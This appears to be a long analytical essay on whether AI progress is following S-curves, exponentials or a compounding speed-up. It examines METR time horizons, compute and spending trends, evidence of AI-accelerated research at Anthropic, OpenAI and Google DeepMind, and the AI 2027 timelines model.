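With a gentler hyperbola, the percentage growth rate starts to fall a little further below the ceiling. For a growth exponent p, it peaks when A is at (p - 1)/p of its ceiling. If p is 1.15, so that each doubling initially takes 10% less time than the last, the peak comes at 13% of the ceiling, about three doublings below it. Shrinking doubling times are therefore no evidence that a ceiling is far away.

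### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that AI might already be past its inflection point. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They took this to mean that a plateau might come soon, but accepted that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

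Their curve had a mean squared error of about 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the first one on LessWrong, because METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested their curves on the data they had used to fit them.

We can check the inflection date because a logistic curve's ceiling is exactly twice its level at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for models released around June 2025, including 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. If the curve was at one and a half to two hours in June, its ceiling was three to four hours.

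AI had probably passed that ceiling before the paper came out. In December 2025, METR published an estimate of almost five hours for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the paper's release. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the lower end of that model's confidence interval as 5.3 hours, which is still above the ceiling. According to the report that Faisal cites, the horizon had reached about a working week by November and was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

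Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability).

Base ability comes mostly from pretraining, while reasoning ability comes from later training and is zero for non-reasoning models. Each follows its own logistic curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability levelled off because further scaling cost too much, and the new reasoning ability kept overall progress going for a while.

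The second model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Its exact ceiling is hard to compare with METR's later estimates, but a generous guess is about 20 hours, half of what recent models can reportedly do. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's five hours, it would have been about ten hours at the start of July. Reasoning was then near its inflection point, so it could contribute at most about one more doubling. The guess assumes that base ability had nearly stopped growing.

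The ECI shows no plateau either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

It seemed reasonable at the time to think that base ability had levelled off, but the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining suggests that the slowdown was temporary. It is less clear how much the renewed progress adds to overall ability, because the ECI and a similar index, the MCI, show no matching break in their trends. In a research note on 5 December, METR hypothesised that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

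### One S-curve after another

The paper's more lasting idea is that AI progress comes from a series of technologies, each with its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple case, in which overall ability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The growth rate drops by a step each time a curve levels off, so with four technologies it falls from four units to three, two, one and then zero.

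A product of this kind can never speed up, so the theorem doesn't describe the faster trend since 2024. The two-part model can speed up, because reasoning starts at zero and its contribution is added to 1. A new technology that arrives late can then make growth faster than before.

Total progress depends on how often new technologies arrive and how much each one adds. Suppose each makes AI 16 times better on some measure before its gains level off. If a new one arrives every 16 months, the measure doubles every four months on average while they keep arriving. If the first wait is 16 months and each later wait is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many arrive within 160 months, and total progress has a finite-time singularity even though each technology's contribution is an S-curve. If new technologies stop arriving, progress plateaus.

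Finding S-curves in parts of AI progress does not show whether overall progress will follow one. Ge and colleagues accept that forecasting AI therefore means judging whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that to people who know the field.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of the record for the fastest aircraft, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last, ramjets, reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, so the record still stands. Someone who correctly forecast the top speed of propeller aircraft would have badly underestimated how fast later aircraft could fly if they had assumed the same limit applied.

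### How long trends last

Alexander's main reply to the S-curve objection is that growth must slow eventually, but not necessarily when someone happens to be analysing it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Solar power forecasters predicted each year that installations would stop accelerating, but installations kept growing at about the same rate as before. Alexander considers the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted the worst of these mistakes.

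These examples show that people often predict a slowdown too early. They can't show how often, because Alexander chose them for being wrong.

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default for trends that nobody understands. Under this law, a process will last about as long again as it already has, because we are probably not seeing it near its very beginning or end. For example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is unlikely to erupt in the next hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago may well erupt in that time.

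Alexander uses a version in which a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, so this formula gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

The answer depends on which trend we mean. AI has been improving quickly for seven years, but the shorter doubling times date only from about 2024. When Alexander was writing in May 2026, the newer trend was a little over two years old, so by the same rule it had a nearly even chance of ending within the next two years. A trend can also end by speeding up, as the earlier one did in 2024.

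The rule would have failed badly for world population. By 1960, population growth had been accelerating for nearly 2,000 years, so the rule implied a chance of about 0.5% that the acceleration would end within a decade. It did, as demographers had expected. Alexander would probably not object, because he recommends the rule only for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. He thinks anyone who predicts that AI will stop short of some level should either model the causes or explain why they reject the default.

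Some of the causes of AI progress are measurable. Developers have been using much more computing power every year, which has required much more money and electricity.

### Compute, money and power

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI. This continues an older trend across AI models in general, whose training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI attributes most of that longer-term growth to higher spending. The inputs behind training compute have grown at very different rates.

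| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | 2.1 years |

The second and fourth rows multiply to about 5.2, which roughly accounts for the first. Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of the growth in training compute has come from spending more money and a quarter from better chips.

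Training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that on current trends developers will reach this limit in about 2027. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

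One developer can also use only a limited share of the world's chips. The yearly growth factor for training compute has been twice that for the computing power of the chips that manufacturers sell. A company that kept this up would need to double its share of the world's new AI computing power every year, and could go from 10% to all of it in little more than three years. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories still use only part of the total, so their compute can grow faster than the industry's for now. Once they have a much larger share, it can grow only as fast as chip production. Production growth has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since.

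Speeding it up again would take enormous sums. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune's October figures for their 2026 plans add up to about $740 billion, an increase of about 80% in one year. Morales (2026) had reported a similar total of $745 billion in July, in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*.

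World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If the four companies doubled their spending every year from $740 billion, they would pass that total in seven to eight years, spending about $95 trillion in 2033 and $189 trillion in 2034. Economic growth of 5% a year would delay this by only about seven months. The spending would strain the economy much sooner, because by 2029 it would reach about $6 trillion a year, or 5% of present world output.

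Analysts already expect capital spending to grow more slowly in percentage terms. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will increase theirs by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. But TrendForce raised its 2027 forecast from 50%, so this limit isn't yet slowing growth as much as analysts expected.

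Electricity and construction also limit how fast computing power can grow. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no one builds a bigger site by then, the computing power of the largest data centre will have grown about 2.2-fold a year, less than half the rate of training compute. Developers could still spread a training run over several sites.

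The construction time also gives the feedback loop from AI revenue to new data centres a generation time of about two years.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. They estimate that doubling training compute alone makes the horizon about 1.4 times as long, and that doubling the compute for experiments as well eventually makes it about 1.85 times as long, because the algorithms improve.

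The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. If the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth rate of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared smaller and larger AI models from the same family, which shared algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, flattening a little at the top. Part of the flattening may be because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text, but it might also be an early sign of diminishing returns.

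They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% time horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

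AI has since passed the starting point of these forecasts. If recent models can already finish tasks that take about a week, they reached that milestone before the slowdown was due to begin. At one doubling every 3.6 months, one-month tasks would follow around mid-2027.

The faster trend since 2024 also counts against the model. If the horizon's growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have sped up by a similar amount. But according to Epoch AI, training compute has grown at a steady rate since 2020, while the horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. Compute for experiments may have grown faster than compute for training, but new methods such as reasoning probably account for much of the speedup. Slower compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth, though perhaps by less than the model predicts.

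### Progress on a fixed amount of compute

Better algorithms could keep raising AI's abilities even if developers stopped adding chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37 times. Their model implies that if that rate continued with no growth in training compute, the horizon would double about every 14 months.

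Algorithmic progress might not continue if computing power stops growing, because developers need computing power to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past innovations researchers could still have discovered if regulators had limited the size of training runs. It concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even if innovations keep requiring more computing power, the typical one in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100 chips and 10^24 operations, which is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

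This supports the view that today's stock of chips could sustain much more research. But researchers on a small budget might overlook an innovation they could have discovered, since some of the most valuable algorithms help mainly at large scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms keep improving forever on fixed compute, but each doubling takes longer than the last. That result assumes that extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments, which is still an open question.

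Physical limits are much further off than economic ones. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. If each operation must erase about a thousand bits, chips could still become roughly 200,000 times more efficient, and designs that avoid erasing bits might in principle do better. As for energy, the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 170 million times as much power as a one-gigawatt data centre draws.

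Together, these margins allow about 45 more doublings of the largest data centre's computing power, an increase of more than ten trillion times. At one doubling every 5.2 months, computing power would reach that limit in about 20 years. If spending kept doubling every year, it would exceed world output about 12 years before that.

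## Telling a one-off speed-up from one that compounds

Measurements from inside AI companies suggest that progress sped up in late 2025 and 2026. If this happened because AI was helping with research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and the speed-up would compound. But some causes speed up progress only once, such as a new training method or a backlog of research that a company applies in one go.

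On a logarithmic plot, a one-off speed-up appears as two straight lines joined at a bend, while a compounding speed-up appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper. On a scale that already behaves like a logarithm, such as the ECI, the same shapes appear on ordinary axes. Suppose such an index rises by 15 points one year and 30 the next. It could then continue in at least three ways.

| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
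|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump, then the old pace | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| One lasting change of pace | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Compounding speed-up | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

More frequent measurements could identify the jump during year 2 because it happens all at once, but one bend in the curve can't show whether another will follow.

Knowing what caused a speed-up doesn't show whether it will compound. AI tools that doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving would bend the growth curve once at most. A company's progress could keep accelerating for years without AI's help if the company found new training methods at ever shorter intervals.

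### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

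METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

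When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

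A jump could still account for part of the speed-up. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fitted well if the line after it was also 1.63 times as steep as before. The figure rose to 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to benefit from Mythos. On this reading, progress sped up, but by less than 1.9 times.

dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double. That would mean two bends rather than one, and a series of ever steeper lines in AECI would amount to superexponential growth in time horizon. But the scores have large error bars, and dprkay accepts that the whole pattern could be noise. This evidence is too weak to establish a second bend.

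METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

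Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

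In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in a private version of the report the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

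### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a doubled pace implies a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The first step splits effective compute into training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from better algorithms. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to double once a year, which gave two doublings of effective compute. Twice that pace is four doublings a year. Training compute still supplies only one, so algorithms have to supply three, which is three times their old rate. If algorithms had originally supplied two-thirds of the growth, they would need to improve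 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

The second step accounts for experiments, which need chips that AI assistance doesn't supply. If labour and experiments matter equally, AI would have to multiply research labour by about four to double progress in algorithms without more experiments, and by about nine to triple it.

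The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Cotra guesses that after several months at the higher pace, the gain in labour has to be about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day in the outside world. Such a gain is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because a team of ten does less than ten times the useful work of one person.

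Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, gives their earlier reports as a median of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4 times for Mythos. A rise from 2 to 12 within the year would be more direct evidence of compounding than any single bend in a capability index. But such self-reports tend to be too high, and Ryan Greenblatt thought the true figure for Mythos was about 1.6.

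Code output also provides some evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagreed.

Cotra's estimate depends on how much experiments matter to research. If labour counted for only a third of research effort, doubling or tripling progress in algorithms would require 8 to 27 times the labour instead of 4 to 9. So if experiments are the main bottleneck, either AI has made researchers even more productive than Cotra estimates, or something other than AI caused much of the acceleration.

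Cotra then considers what happens if better AI keeps making researchers faster. Naively extrapolating the compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside forecasters had projected. The assessment surprised many of them. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself had expected more and changed his views less.

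The extrapolation depends on how fast AI's contribution grows. Ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of human researchers grows only slowly, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, which would appear as a straight line after the bend. If the contribution stopped growing, progress would drift back towards its old pace. Progress would speed up again only if the contribution grew faster than was needed to hold the new pace. A straight line after the bend would therefore be compatible with AI becoming more and more useful.

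Even a tenfold gain may not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. In Cotra's model, ten times the labour raises total research effort about 3.2-fold if computing power for experiments stays fixed. Spread over 16 ECI points, as in the calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, this is about 7.5% a point, while the loop needs about 15% if the returns ratio r is 1 and 7% if it is 2.1. The models behind the tenfold figure are newer and have gained more than 16 points, so their average gain per point is even smaller. Progress could still accelerate without passing this test, because the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show, and because companies are still adding chips.

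### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement: the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had also included. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll, the ratio is between about 4 and 10, depending on how METR fits the trend.

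The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year, in relative terms, and then began to rise by about 17% a year. Nine months at the new pace reduce loss as much as five years at the old one. The speed-up is more striking because, under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computing power reduces loss by less each year.

The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but doesn't rule it out. One possible problem is that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. That change came about two years before the bend, so it could have distorted the early part of the record but wouldn't by itself explain faster progress in 2026.

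A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) notes that the bend coincides with a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use its chips for larger training runs.

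The timing fits this account. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and the next major base model, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI could therefore have scaled up at least once after Spud without any help from AI systems doing research. A model that came out in February or March also depended on research from 2025, when AI agents were much less useful. gw calls this account the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is certainly right.

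A delay of this kind makes progress look slower before the bend and faster after it, and both effects inflate the ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one. The loss for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics, an average of roughly 0.06 a year over about four years. If the slow years and the fast months belong to one delayed improvement, that average is the fairer baseline, and the recent pace is a little under three times as fast rather than seven.

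### Anthropic's curve and the capability indices

Anthropic's figures allow a partial test of gw's explanation, because the company had not had the same delay. On 4 December, its chief science officer published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

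If gw's account is right, this is what we would expect for the size of OpenAI's bend. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. The two companies measured loss on different data, so subtracting one curve from the other can't show how much acceleration remains.

Anthropic's curve ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the last has a much lower loss and a substantially higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. It also quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that the company trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. This fits METR's view that faster growth in training compute isn't behind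 the acceleration. But one new model well below the old trend could still be another one-off jump, and Anthropic has not released it for others to test.

OpenAI's bend doesn't appear in the ECI or in METR's own index, the MCI, though it should if better pretraining makes models more capable. One possible explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, as METR suggested in a note of 5 December. Techkoll reports that this ability can raise benchmark scores even when pretraining loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use tokens flexibly.

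The main source of OpenAI's progress may have shifted from reasoning to pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, loss barely improved, but models learned to make much better use of long reasoning. In 2026 pretraining improved quickly, and if gains from reasoning slowed at the same time, total capability could have risen along a straight line throughout. The bend in loss would then reflect a change in the source of progress rather than in its overall speed. This explanation is a hypothesis from the METR note, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

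Other evidence confirms that loss doesn't capture a large part of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose about half as fast (95% range: 35% to 75%) as the best score among open models. Ivanov was unsure whether this would also hold for the leading companies' closed models.

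People design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks. dprkay suggests that this could bias ECI and AECI towards straight lines. If so, the lack of a break in ECI is only weak evidence against a real acceleration.

### One step at each company

After METR published its assessment, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offered the strongest alternative to a compounding speed-up at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes begun two years earlier, nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about twofold, at different times.

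The public trend in ECI became about twice as steep in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the acceleration came from OpenAI, which then had most of the leading models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its rate also about doubled. Its trend was roughly a straight line before and after that change. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it is now improving faster again and has taken the lead.

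The leading edge of AI is therefore not moving four times as fast as in 2023, as it would be if its pace had doubled twice. Most people attribute OpenAI's acceleration to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, since AI agents were too weak in 2024 to speed up research much. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later acceleration shouldn't have the same cause. People may be crediting AI assistance with a speed-up that came from Anthropic adopting the same training method later.

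One cause would then explain both accelerations, and METR's finding that non-AI factors contributed in late 2025 fits this well. OpenAI's researchers also use powerful AI agents, yet the ECI shows no second acceleration at OpenAI. If agents alone had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should probably have benefited too.

But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't directly explain the faster fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss in 2026, if that fall is real. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and pretraining, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its reasons are redacted, so readers can't check that judgement as they can the reinforcement learning explanation.

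Both explanations could also be true. Reinforcement learning could have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it going once the easiest gains were gone.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

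This is evidence that widespread use of AI for coding doesn't automatically double the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, where AI may do more of the research itself. Google DeepMind also used its own index, which outsiders can't compare with AECI.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, later gave AI more credit. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, Google DeepMind might need increasing help from AI just to keep its index rising at a steady rate. Or the pace may have picked up after the period the October report covered. An interview can't show which explanation is right, and executives have commercial reasons to emphasise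 such gains.

### What the next measurements could show

The clearest evidence for compounding would be a second bend that no new training method or unusually large training run could explain. Such a bend may take a while to detect. On METR's graph, AECI is now rising by about 29 points a year. The table compares three possibilities for the next year.

| Months from now | Points gained if the pace stays the same | If the pace rises by half over the year | If the pace doubles over the year |
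|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| 12 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 41.8 |

After six months, even a pace that is on course to double gives a lead of less than three points. dprkay found differences of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seem to be versions of the same model, so a single release could easily hide the effect or be mistaken for it. After a year, the lead would be about 13 points and much easier to detect.

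Comparing companies could help sooner. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's trend line should stay straight, and other developers should speed up once, when they adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI adopted it in 2024, so a further acceleration there would favour AI assistance as the explanation. Reinforcement learning also can't keep taking a larger share of training compute for long, and dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again. If progress slowed once the share stopped growing, the training method would look like the cause of the speed-up, but if progress continued at the new pace, it would need another explanation.

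The backlog account predicts that OpenAI's loss will fall more slowly once the company has used up its delayed research and spare computing power. Several more models on or below the current steep line would count against this account. That evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's loss also kept falling faster and if capability scores on a wide range of tasks began to rise faster.

Measuring research productivity directly would give the best evidence about the mechanism. Repeated staff surveys would be weak evidence unless researchers checked them against how long comparable projects took with and without AI. Todd also suggests watching the price of renting chips, which should rise if AI labour becomes much more valuable. By spring 2026, prices had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. But ordinary demand for AI products can also raise chip prices, so an increase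 would support the idea of a feedback loop without showing that it was strong enough to compound.

Slower progress in 2027 would be evidence that the 2026 speed-up was a one-off only if developers had not chosen to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow its improvement of AI. If developers did so, analysts would need to know how much research labour and computing power each company had held back.

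## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. One of several accompanying quantitative forecasts extends METR's time-horizon trend, and in 40% to 45% of its simulations the horizon follows a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The simulations stop at a finite horizon, so the forecast doesn't require the horizon to become infinite, but the asymptote still strongly affects the dates they produce.

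### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They define this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

The simpler method starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's estimates of about seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. The simulation then runs until the horizon reaches a target. Eli Lifland set the target at 10 years of human working time and Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months. Lifland thought an AI that could handle six-month projects in a real company would be good enough, but chose a much higher figure because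 METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the best engineers. His 80% range for the target ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The method then makes two smaller adjustments, adding about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough and subtracting about one month because companies have better models than they have released. It also assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. It measures the doublings in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and as research speeds up, each calendar month contains more of that progress.

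Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant before this speed-up, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected doubling times to shrink mainly because the skills needed for long tasks seem to carry over to longer ones. For a person, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects. Someone who can plan a month's work, notice mistakes and recover from them already has most of the skills a two-month project requires. Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure this would hold for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also cited METR's shorter doubling time since 2024, but noted that it was based on few data points.

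Lifland trusted a second method more, which depends less on the shape of the curve. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then extends the time horizon to about 90 hours, which takes only about five doublings. It then adds months for other obstacles, such as handling very large codebases and working without automatic feedback. With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 under the first method and December 2028 under the second. After allowing for what the models left out, his overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

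### How the assumed shape sets the date

In the earlier example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity after 40 months. After 20 doublings, only 4.9 of those months remain. Making the target 1,000 times harder at that point adds ten doublings, which take about three months in total. If every doubling took four months, those ten would take 40 months.

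The table applies the same arithmetic to the model's central settings, starting in mid-March 2025. It leaves out the speed-up from AI research and the two smaller adjustments.

| Length of each doubling | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| Always 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 | Never |
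| 10% longer than the last | February 2031 | March 2039 | Never |

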